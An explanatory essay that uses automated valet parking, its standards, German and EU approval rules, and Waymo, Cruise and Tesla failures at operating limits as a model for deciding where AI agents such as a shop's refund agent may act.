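# Automated valet parking as a model for limiting where AI agents may act

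## What is automated valet parking, and what is an operational design domain?

Automated valet parking lets an empty car drive itself inside a parking facility. The driver gets out at a drop-off area, the car drives to a space and parks, and it drives to a pick-up area when the driver wants it back. The international standard for these systems, ISO 23374-1 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2023), covers driving only "within a prescribed area of a parking facility". It also assumes that a service provider takes charge of the car during its stay, so it does not apply when owners send their cars off to park without a provider.

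The engineers behind these systems chose a small place and equipped it, rather than trying to build a car that can drive anywhere. They also arranged for the car to stop when the conditions for driving no longer hold. AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, raise a related problem. They do well in some circumstances and badly in others, so somebody has to decide where they may act.

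### One car through garage P6

P6 is a multistorey car park at Stuttgart Airport, 80 metres from the terminal. It has 798 spaces, according to *P6 Stuttgart Airport*, a web page by its operator, APCOA. In November 2022, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved a parking system there under a 2021 law on driverless vehicles. Mercedes-Benz and the supplier Bosch had developed the system together. Bosch's press release, *World first*, describes it as the first parking function of its kind officially approved for commercial use.

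The driver needs an eligible car and books a space in the Mercedes app beforehand. At first, only certain S-Class and EQS models built since July 2022 were eligible. At the garage, the driver stops in the drop-off area, everyone gets out, and the driver starts the parking manoeuvre from the phone. The system then checks whether the route to the booked space is clear and whether the other technical requirements are met. If they are, the garage's infrastructure takes control of the car, and the driver can walk away only after the app confirms this.

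The car sets off by itself and uses the ramps if its space is on another floor. Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the driving corridor and supply the information that guides the car, which the car's own electronics turn into driving manoeuvres. When the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops and waits until the route is clear. Later the driver summons the car by phone, and it drives to the pick-up area.

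VDA's *Automated Valet Parking* (March 2023), the German car industry's specification for garages that guide cars, defines terms for the process. The operation zone is the part of the facility where automated driving can take place, which may be a single floor. Authority is the right and ability to perform certain tasks on the car. The driver hands it to the service provider at drop-off and gets it back at pick-up. A session runs from check-in to check-out and typically contains at least two missions, one to the parking space and one to the pick-up area. The session also marks the period when the system is responsible for the car, so there should never be a moment when nobody is responsible.

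The garage system also has to identify the car before moving it. 5GAA's *Automated Valet Parking Technology Assessment and Use Case Implementation Description* (2022), a technical report from a connected-vehicle association, describes a handover in which the car flashes its hazard lights as part of the identification procedure.

P6 had only two spaces for self-parking cars when its test phase began, according to Bosch's *Stuttgart airport set to welcome fully automated and driverless parking*. After the approval, Bosch announced a plan to equip 15 more APCOA garages, starting with four spaces in each. *Revolutionizing Parking* (Danielson, 2023) reports that Mercedes-Benz had extended the function to the E-Class and two electric SUVs by November 2023. A European Union regulation of 2026 describes the technology as ready for large-scale production and deployment. It is unclear whether the service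 still runs at P6. APCOA's page for the garage does not mention driverless parking, and Flughafen Stuttgart's *Neubau Smart Battery Park (SBP)* (2025) shows that the airport has been looking for a planner for the façade of a new P6 building.

### Level 4 and the conditions attached to it

The P6 system counts as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The scale is defined in SAE's document J3016, the 2018 edition of which is titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. At Levels 1 and 2, a person still drives, with help. From Level 3 up, the system does all the moment-to-moment driving, which includes watching the surroundings and reacting to them but not choosing the destination.

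Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when something goes wrong. A Level 3 system may prompt a person to take over, and that person has to be ready to do so. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to safety without anyone's help, which an empty car needs. The level applies to the feature that is switched on, so the same Mercedes can be at Level 4 inside P6 and at Level 0 on the road outside. SAE International gives a parking valet as one example of a Level 4 feature.

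Unlike a Level 5 system, a Level 4 system works only under certain conditions, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These conditions may concern the environment, geography, time of day, or the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features, among other things. BSI, the British standards body, uses the same definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023).

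A car's ODD is the set of conditions its makers designed it to operate in. The car might drive perfectly well outside those conditions, but its makers give no assurance about how it will behave there.

A geofence, which limits where a vehicle may operate, is usually part of an ODD but seldom the whole of it, although people often treat the two as the same. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that may operate only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. At midnight, that vehicle is outside its ODD even if it is still on the base. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, give a much longer list of things to specify, including slope and surface friction, glare, local traffic customs, the delay and reliability of communications, and how up to date the map is. They also want designers to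 state which rare events the system should handle and which lie outside its domain.

Suppose the power fails in P6 while a car is on its way to a space. The car is still on the right floor of the right garage, well inside any geofence, but the lights are out, and cameras need a minimum of illumination, a limitation that Koopman and Fratrik emphasize. The building's sensors and the wireless link may have failed as well. ISO 23374-1 sets requirements for lighting and wireless communication as well as for the operation zone, so a garage in a blackout no longer provides what the system needs. The car has to stop to keep to its ODD, even though a system that checked only its position would keep driving.

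SAE International uses "fallback" for what a person or a system does after a relevant failure or on leaving the ODD. A person may resume driving. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not complete its trip. On a road, this might mean switching on the hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder and calling for help, or just stopping in the lane. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a Level 4 system that reaches this state after a catastrophic event such as a complete power failure. In a garage, the minimal risk condition is usually a secured standstill, meaning that the car stops and cannot roll away. In a system like P6's, the car may move only while the garage keeps renewing its driving permission, a message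 that expires within about a second, so in a blackout the car would stop once the renewals ceased. 5GAA expects that people can move the cars by hand in a total power failure.

The term "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous, as a post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains. J3016 lets the condition vary with the type of failure and the circumstances. For example, a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in a live traffic lane. If that counts as a minimal risk condition because it was the best the damaged system could do, then any system that manages to stop will always reach one, and nothing distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3. The post proposes two terms instead. The "attainable" condition is the best the system can achieve in its actual state. The "expected" condition is what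 a working system could have achieved with that vehicle on that road. A Level 4 system that falls short of the expected condition has failed, even if it reached the attainable one.

The two probably coincide more often in a garage. VDA's protocol is for speeds up to 10 km/h, and at that speed stopping in place is often about as good as anything else the car could do, although a car stopped on the only exit ramp would still get in the way.

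### How car and garage share the driving

ISO 23374-1 allows three designs, which Japan's economy ministry (METI) summarises in *New International Standard published for “Automated Valet Parking Systems” Formulated by Japan* (2023). In type 1 the vehicle controls itself, in type 2 the infrastructure controls the vehicle, and in type 3 the two collaborate. METI proposed the standard in 2017 and developed it jointly with Germany. The standard includes all three types because different countries had developed different methods; type 3 draws on a Japanese demonstration project.

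Bosch's account of P6 fits type 2, which is also the design that VDA specifies. Here a garage-side system, the remote vehicle operation, watches the operation zone and guides the car. Even within type 2 the division of labour can vary:

- In type 2.1 the garage sends a path together with the car's current position and orientation, and the car works out how to follow the path.
- In type 2.2 the garage sends values for acceleration and curvature, which go directly to the car's actuators.
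- Type 2.3 adds target positions to those values, so that the car can follow the path more accurately.

The choice of design affects which equipment can detect a change in conditions. A sensor on a garage pillar may detect a child behind a corner before the car's own sensors could, but a car that depends on the garage sensor has much less information once the connection drops. ISO's test scenarios include both an infant behind a curve and a communication failure.

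ISO also distinguishes two traffic environments. In mixed traffic, driverless cars share the operation zone with ordinary cars and pedestrians. In exclusive traffic, the facility keeps everyone else out of the zone while the driverless cars are moving. P6 was almost certainly mixed traffic, since its first self-parking cars had two spaces in a working public garage.

Mixed traffic is harder for the driving system to handle, and ISO sets additional requirements for it. The test scenes include a child crossing, a cyclist approaching, a parked car pulling out suddenly, and an infant lying partly underneath a parked vehicle. Exclusive traffic removes most of these hazards, but somebody then has to keep people out. An operator can therefore make driverless parking safer by improving the system or by simplifying the place where it works. Most public roads can't be simplified nearly as much.

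### An AI agent with a refund to handle

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. Some agents are built on a large language model, which takes instructions as text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define these agents by a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the result, and repeats. They note that self-driving cars have such a loop too, but see language-model agents as different because they are general-purpose.

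A shop might use an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle was delivered last week. It checks the shop's refund policy, decides that the customer qualifies, and instructs the payment system to return €40. Once it sees the confirmation, it writes to the customer. If the order number had been wrong, it could have searched by name or asked the customer.

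To use the payment system, the model outputs a request for an action. Surrounding software, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

The agent's tools are the operations this software lets it perform, which here are looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending an email. Its credentials are the passwords, keys or similar proofs that other systems require before accepting its requests. Without a credential for the payment system, the agent could draft a refund but not pay it. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach.

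A sandbox is a little like a geofence. The shop's agent could stay inside its sandbox, use only its own tools and a valid credential, and still send €400 instead of €40. It could also refund the same kettle twice because the order database contained last month's records. In that second case, as in the garage during the blackout, every technical boundary would be intact, but a condition the work depended on would no longer hold.

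At P6, the companies could describe where the car would drive, fit the building with sensors, and get the system approved for that one building. The car checks in before it moves and stops if the required conditions are no longer met. An agent that issues refunds is not confined to a building, and the money ends up in an account that the shop does not control. Can people still let an agent act only where they have shown its behaviour to be acceptable, and make it stop everywhere else?

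## Who approves a garage for driverless parking, and what does the approval cover?

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz twice obtained official permission for driverless parking in Stuttgart. In 2019 they received a special permit to use development vehicles in the Mercedes-Benz Museum garage. Bosch describes it as the world's first permit for automated valet parking without human oversight in a garage's everyday operation. The November 2022 approval allowed commercial operation with customers' cars at P6.

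Between those dates Germany passed its law on driverless vehicles. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes the rules. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 vehicles on public roads, but only in defined operating areas. An operating area is a section of public road space with a fixed location and extent. The legislature left open what an operating area must look like so that many kinds would be possible.

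An operating area is much like a geofence. Officials consider the other conditions in a car's ODD when they decide whether the car and the place are compatible.

### One approval for the car, another for the place

The procedure is in the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), a 2022 ordinance from the transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating permit for the vehicle. The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, applies separately to an authority of the federal state for approval of the area.

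To get the vehicle permit, the manufacturer submits an operating manual, a safety concept, an IT security concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. It also has to show that the car copes with environmental conditions that tests can't reproduce. The tests must be able to prove that the car is safer than cars with human drivers. Testers may cause faults on purpose and take the car into surroundings that don't match its intended operating area. The manufacturer needs the KBA's approval before making any later changes to the car.

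For the area, the keeper draws the boundaries on a digital map and describes the purpose and conditions of operation. The state authority then has to establish four things:

- The car can handle the driving in this area by itself, going by what the KBA's permit states.
- The road infrastructure meets the technical requirements in that permit.
- The operation would not endanger people much more than ordinary local traffic does.
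- No other public interest, such as pollution control, stands in the way.

The KBA's permit describes what the car needs, and the state authority checks whether a particular place provides it. In this check, the authority may ignore unforeseeable events such as natural disasters. It approves the place as it stands, so the keeper must report changes to the conditions of the approval without delay. The authority can suspend the approval while the infrastructure temporarily falls short, and it must revoke the approval if it learns that the car has driven itself outside the area.

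State authorities have had little practice at approving operating areas. In *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, Fischer and Hartmann of the German research centre DLR write that automated driving projects in Germany had run only on test permits, with a safety driver aboard, so nobody had experience with area approvals. The transport ministry published a guide for the state authorities in 2024. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asks for the guide to be more specific and binding in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). It would then like one central body, such as the KBA, to take over the area approvals, and eventually wants a harmonised approval for the whole EU.

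### The technical supervisor

The 2021 law also requires "technical supervision". According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the supervisor must be a person who can deactivate the car during operation and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't drive, and the car must be able to operate without constant monitoring.

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the car stops because driving round the van would break a traffic rule. The car proposes a manoeuvre and sends data to help the supervisor judge the situation. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or leave the car where it is. If the supervisor specifies a different manoeuvre, the car must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

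The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires a supervisor to have a degree in engineering or a state technician's certificate, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence and a fairly clean driving record. When a car has put itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and document the result, before allowing the car to continue. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must drive the car manually until the defect is repaired.

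The keeper must also arrange a test drive every day before operation begins, followed by a check of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors, and a full inspection every 90 days. This is reasonable for a company with a fleet of shuttles, but the owner of an S-Class is unlikely to do it just to park at the airport.

The industry raised this problem while the law was still a draft. Bitkom (2021) warned that the keeper's duties only partly fitted automated valet parking, and that private consumers could not fulfil them. It also objected to the rule that a car must go into a minimal risk condition when its radio link breaks. In a garage like P6 that rule makes little difference, because a car that depends on the building's sensors has to stop anyway when it loses contact with them.

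### Which route did P6 take?

P6 probably didn't go through the two-part procedure. The AFGBV has a second, much shorter route for driving functions that are already installed in a car and activated later. The KBA approves these if the car meets technical requirements that the KBA sets itself.

VDA (2021), the car industry's response to the draft law, quotes a letter in which the transport ministry names this route as the legal basis for automated valet parking. VDA added that rules for shuttles did not suit privately owned cars that people also drive themselves. Mercedes-Benz's rollout also fits the shorter route, since the service appeared in the owner's app menu, ready to activate, once it was available for that car. In its account of the approval, Bosch names the KBA and the federal ministry but no Baden-Württemberg state authority.

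This reading would also explain an odd statement from the KBA, which told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages in April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany held an operating permit corresponding to Level 4. An approval to activate a function is legally different from an operating permit, so the statement could be true despite P6. However, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste paper that reports the statement also describes Level 4 driving in Germany as limited to trials, and finds that no company had moved a Level 4 pilot project into regular operation. That is hard to reconcile with a commercial service at P6, unless the service never got far or had ended by then.

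It is unclear whether a state authority had to approve the garage. The AFGBV restricts every vehicle with an autonomous driving function to an approved area, but the area can be approved only if the vehicle has a full operating permit, which the shorter route does not provide. If no state authority was involved, the KBA in effect judged the car and the garage together.

### Type approval and the end of the 1,500 limit

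Under EU type approval, an authority in one member state approves a type of vehicle or system, and the approval then holds across the Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the first such rules for driverless systems. They covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a predefined route between two hubs, and automated valet parking "within predefined parking facilities". For valet parking, the car had to be a dual-mode vehicle, one that a person can also drive.

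Manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU. This limit came from the small-series scheme, which exempts low-volume vehicles from certain rules. The Commission explained in 2022 that driverless technology was still hard to make safe, that developers had tested only a few prototypes, and that small series would let authorities gain experience quickly.

The European Commission, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), allowed authorities to approve cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, the first driverless use without a limit on numbers. It did so because systems ready for large-scale production already exist and because United Nations rules on steering and braking now include requirements for dual-mode vehicles. These cars can therefore meet the ordinary rules for whole vehicles and no longer need the exemptions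 that came with the limit. Because numbers would be unlimited, the Commission also added technical requirements and tests in a new Annex V.

The definition of automated valet parking changed at the same time. The term now means a vehicle with an automated feature "for parking applications within an operational design domain". The definition no longer mentions predefined parking facilities or requires the car to be a dual-mode vehicle. The system may still operate with or without equipment in the building.

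### What Annex V requires

The manufacturer specifies the ODD and the top speed, which may not exceed 30 km/h, three times the speed for which VDA wrote its protocol. In normal operation, the feature may switch on or off only in a parking space or a designated transition location, such as a drop-off area, and only after a check of the ODD conditions. If the ODD excludes passengers, the car must not operate with a person or an animal inside.

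The European Commission's collision rules are stricter for driverless parking than for driverless vehicles in general. The car must avoid all collisions with people, vehicles or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in its way. This requirement is easier to meet at walking pace than on a motorway.

The provisions require the car to go directly into a minimal risk condition when it recognises misuse or damage to itself. If it only appears to have left its operational design domain (ODD), for example because of a brief positioning error, it may carry on as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. It may leave a minimal risk condition when a driver switches to manual mode and drives it away.

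The manufacturer chooses test scenarios from a list to suit its ODD, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can demand more scenarios. In one test, testers place an object in the car's way in up to eight positions, including behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space. In others, they cover a sensor, cut the wireless signal, disconnect a sensor's data link, or cause a critical fault in the garage's equipment. No scenario on the list has the car drive up to the boundary of its ODD, although the general rules for automated driving systems require authorities to check behaviour there.

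Annex V calls the object in the first test the "smallest relevant object", defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and leaves the manufacturer to specify it. This definition is weak because, taken literally, it would give a system that detects only larger people a larger test object. The duty to avoid all collisions counts against that reading, and an alert authority would presumably reject it.

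### Does somebody certify each garage?

The KBA approved the system for use only in the P6 garage, so in that case it was accurate to describe driverless parking as certified only for specific car parks, as people often do. The approval would not have covered a customer's suitable S-Class in another garage, even one with the same ramps and lighting.

Under type approval in 2026, the description no longer holds as a general rule, because Annex V contains no step at which an authority inspects and approves an individual garage. The European Commission makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the requirements, even when another company runs the service. The operating manual has to name the people responsible for safe operation and include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The car itself also has a safeguard. In one test, it stands at a transition location where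 the infrastructure supplies inadequate information, and the feature must not activate.

Approval still depends on individual locations. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is non-binding guidance written for the Commission on how authorities should treat the ODD. Under this guidance, the manufacturer defines the ODD and must justify it to the approval authority, with evidence that the system meets the requirements in the actual locations the ODD includes. If the manufacturer adds a location, the authority should amend the type approval, possibly after further tests. Once the approval is in place, nobody should need to repeat the verification on site.

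The authority does most of this checking by reviewing the manufacturer's evidence. It also has to carry out or witness some physical tests, but Ciuffo and colleagues note that these can take place at a test facility that reproduces the conditions of the ODD, so the authority doesn't necessarily visit the garage.

Two manufacturers could therefore get quite different approvals. One might list twenty garages by name and need an amendment for each addition. The other might describe a kind of garage, with a minimum level of lighting, a maximum ramp slope and a certain set of sensors. The new definition seems to permit the second approach, but Ciuffo and colleagues wrote before that definition existed, and their demand for evidence about actual locations fits the first approach better. It is unclear how authorities will treat the second approach, which is the more interesting one for AI agents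 because their surroundings change too often for anyone to approve them one by one.

National rules can add requirements. The European Commission left member states free to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic, but did not oblige them to predefine any parking facilities. In Germany, for example, a permit from another EU country can replace the KBA's if the KBA finds it equivalent, but the keeper still needs a state authority to approve the area. A car with an EU approval might therefore need a local check in one country but not in another.

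### What ISO 23374-1 tests

ISO's standard supplies requirements and test procedures that manufacturers, garage operators and authorities can use, but ISO itself doesn't approve anything. The standard is meant to let cars from different makers work in garages run by different organisations, so it covers the garage as well as the car. The garage needs lighting, wireless communication and a device for stopping operation, and the system has to check whether a particular car and garage are compatible.

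The ISO tests consist of three longer scenarios (entering, re-parking and exiting) and 26 shorter scenes. Six of the scenes involve an infant, for example in a parking spot, near a ramp or beside a parked car. ISO is more specific about test objects than Annex V, which lets the manufacturer choose the smallest one. ISO gives the manufacturer more room on speed. Most of its tests don't prescribe a speed but refer to a "designed speed", which the system chooses for the situation, such as a slower approach to a blind corner.

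"Out of operation zone" is one of the basic scenes, grouped with ramps and identification of the car, so the spatial limit is to be tested in its own right.

"Communication failure" belongs to a separate group on emergency stopping, along with a scene in which the car receives a command to stop. ISO distinguishes an emergency stop from a pause. A car that gives way to another car is pausing, and it resumes by itself when the way is clear. After an emergency stop, the system cannot continue until a human confirms that it may, so regaining the signal would not be enough.

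ISO's standard excludes driverless parking that the car's user starts directly, meaning that an owner gets out and sends the car off to find a space using only its own sensors. In that case there may be no provider to check whether the garage is suitable, nobody responsible for maintaining the lighting or the radio link, and no operator to help when the car gets stuck, so the standard's requirements for these roles would apply to nobody. Drivers at P6 also start the process from a phone, but the exclusion doesn't cover them because a service provider takes charge of the car.

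The EU's definition has no such exclusion, so a car that parks itself at its owner's command, with no equipment in the building, could qualify for type approval as automated valet parking if it meets Annex V. Under ISO's standard, the same car would not count as an automated valet parking system. This difference matters when comparing parking with other kinds of automation, because much of the parking model's appeal comes from the prepared building and the provider who watches over it.

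### How far the service has spread

In 2022 Bosch planned to equip several hundred garages worldwide "in the next few years". It is unclear how many facilities run such a service today. P6 is the only garage whose approval for commercial use is well documented, and the 15 further APCOA garages were only announced. The findings of the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages in May 2026 make a large network unlikely in Germany, at least, though other countries may have got further.

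Now that the 1,500 limit has ended, manufacturers can sell as many capable cars as they like. But a car that relies on a garage's sensors can park itself only where they are installed, and garage owners have little reason to pay for them until enough of their customers drive such cars.

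## How do such limits fail on public roads?

A garage operator can install lighting, keep pedestrians out and close a floor for repairs. A driverless taxi company works on streets that other people manage, and a road crew or heavy rain can change those streets between trips. Much of the evidence on how limits fail there comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. It offers rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

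### Closed lanes inside the mapped area

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and by the following spring its cars were driving into roadworks. The company listed the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to SFist (2026), a passenger who rode that week posted that the car had gone through cones and sped up to highway speed among the construction trucks while police chased it.

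Waymo said the May entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If it gave too much priority to other hazards, a car might have had good evidence of a closure and driven in anyway to avoid another hazard.

These freeways were inside the area where Waymo let its cars drive, so a geofence would have helped only if somebody had redrawn it for the night. Waymo began to do something similar, with operational changes to identify planned construction zones before cars reached them. Its remedy also included software that recognises the zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that public rides came back first in Phoenix.

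Waymo's cars started entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, uses Waymo's recall documents to count eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another software fix, released on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

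*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, gave a different date, 5 November, for an entry by three cars. The DMV may be describing a separate event, or one of the dates may be wrong. Either way, the entries continued for months after the June remedy.

On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco also tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

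California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesman said the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban covers testing as well as rides. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

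On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. While it worked on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, it kept the cars off all freeways. Both the company and the regulator had gone back to a simple geofence because they could not rely on the cars to notice a closed lane.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures. Its July recall report lists the failures but not the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The timing of the incidents is more informative. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas a human driver may well see cones that the previous driver missed.

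### Detecting that a condition has lapsed

To stay within a limit, a car needs evidence that a condition has changed, must interpret that evidence correctly, and must then put the limit ahead of finishing the trip while there is still room to act. The Phoenix cars failed at the second step because they did not recognise the closure signs they passed.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep and slowed down, but drove on. The failure came at the last step, in how the car responded to what it detected, so a better sensor would not necessarily have helped.

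On the same day, Waymo changed its cars' "approved scope of operation", in effect narrowing their ODD. It used weather-related controls and map changes to rule out more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. A car has trouble judging the depth of water in front of it, but the company can check the forecast and the map before the car sets off. The restrictions also keep cars off some roads that turn out to be dry. Waymo described the change as an interim measure while it developed a final remedy.

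Sometimes a car loses sight of the evidence for a limit that still applies. The second November recall concerns intersections where police officers or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A car therefore has to remember an officer's instruction after losing sight of the officer, and it needs some rule for when the instruction ends. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

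School buses raised a similar problem, although in this case the signal was still active. US drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its stop arm extended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus in September 2025, then proceeded before the bus had retracted the arm. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

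A limit is of little use unless the car, or someone who can instruct it, can detect when the condition behind the limit no longer holds. The garage makes this easier by requiring the car to have current permission to drive, so the car stays still if a message is lost. On public roads, however, a driverless car keeps going unless it finds a reason to stop, so it will drive through a row of cones if it fails to notice them.

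California has tried to give public officials a more direct way to communicate closures to driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes 2026 rules that let emergency officials close an area to these cars during an incident. The officials send the request electronically to the manufacturer, which must direct its fleet out of the area or away from it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

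This gives a city some of the control that a garage operator has, but only if an official knows about the problem and sends the request. The power is also meant for emergencies, so ordinary roadworks may not qualify, even though a planned closure should be among the easiest changes to announce in advance.

### When stopping is the hazard

A car that can't tell whether its operating conditions still hold can add to a traffic jam by stopping, even though stopping seems cautious. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut in San Francisco that affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stood still at intersections and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

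Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. However, so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

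One car at a broken traffic light can sensibly ask a person for help and wait for the answer. This works less well when one event causes hundreds of cars to need help from the same small group of people. A company that plans its staffing around unrelated problems will have too few people when a whole district loses power. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively and stop less.

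At a city intersection, a stationary car can hold up buses and fire engines, and on a freeway other vehicles may hit it at high speed. This may be one reason Waymo's June software slows a car that could be in a construction zone instead of stopping it where it is. A stopped car also interferes with California's new emergency zones, because it can't obey an order to leave while it waits for remote help.

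Regulators have started to consider stops worth counting. An April 2025 draft of the California DMV's rules would require companies applying for a deployment permit to report any immobilisation of their vehicles in the previous 12 months.

After a crash, a driverless car can do more harm by pulling over than by staying where it stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over out of traffic with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

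Pulling over is a standard fallback, but it was the wrong one for the Cruise car because the software had incorrectly identified what had happened. The software lacked the pedestrian's location, so it could not determine which of the car's options was safe.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because the company had not been open with the regulator about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after certain kinds of crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

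Cruise made its cars more likely to stay stopped, while Waymo responded to the power cut by making its cars more likely to keep going. Both changes were reasonable. Stopping is safe only in some places and situations, so designers have to plan where a driverless car can stop as carefully as where it can drive.

### When the user has to judge the limit

Tesla's Summon features resemble automated valet parking without the garage equipment or the service provider. An owner standing in a car park can make the empty car drive over by holding down a button in a phone app, and the car stops when the owner lets go. Tesla tells owners to watch the car and its surroundings and to use the feature only in places such as car parks and driveways.

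The owner therefore decides whether the place is suitable, notices when conditions change and acts as the fallback. In a garage like P6, the provider and the building's sensors do this work.

In January 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.6 million Teslas after reports of four crashes with the newest version, called Actually Smart Summon. The cars had failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. The agency said users had too little time to prevent a crash, even if they could see the car and released the button. An owner 30 metres away may not see that the car is about to clip a post until the two are nearly touching, and the command to stop then has to travel from the phone to the car.

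NHTSA appears to have found that crashes were rare and the damage minor, and to have closed the investigation in 2026 after Tesla updated the software. Low speed was probably a major reason the harm was small, as it is in a garage. The case is weak evidence that Summon is dangerous, but it shows that a person adds little protection when the system gives them a poor view and a second or less to react.

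### A safer fleet with badly handled limits

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. It counts the crashes its cars were in while driving without a human driver, whoever caused them. It then uses police crash records and traffic data to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo adjusts this estimate for where in each city its cars drive, since some streets have many more crashes than others, and for minor injuries that people never report to the police.

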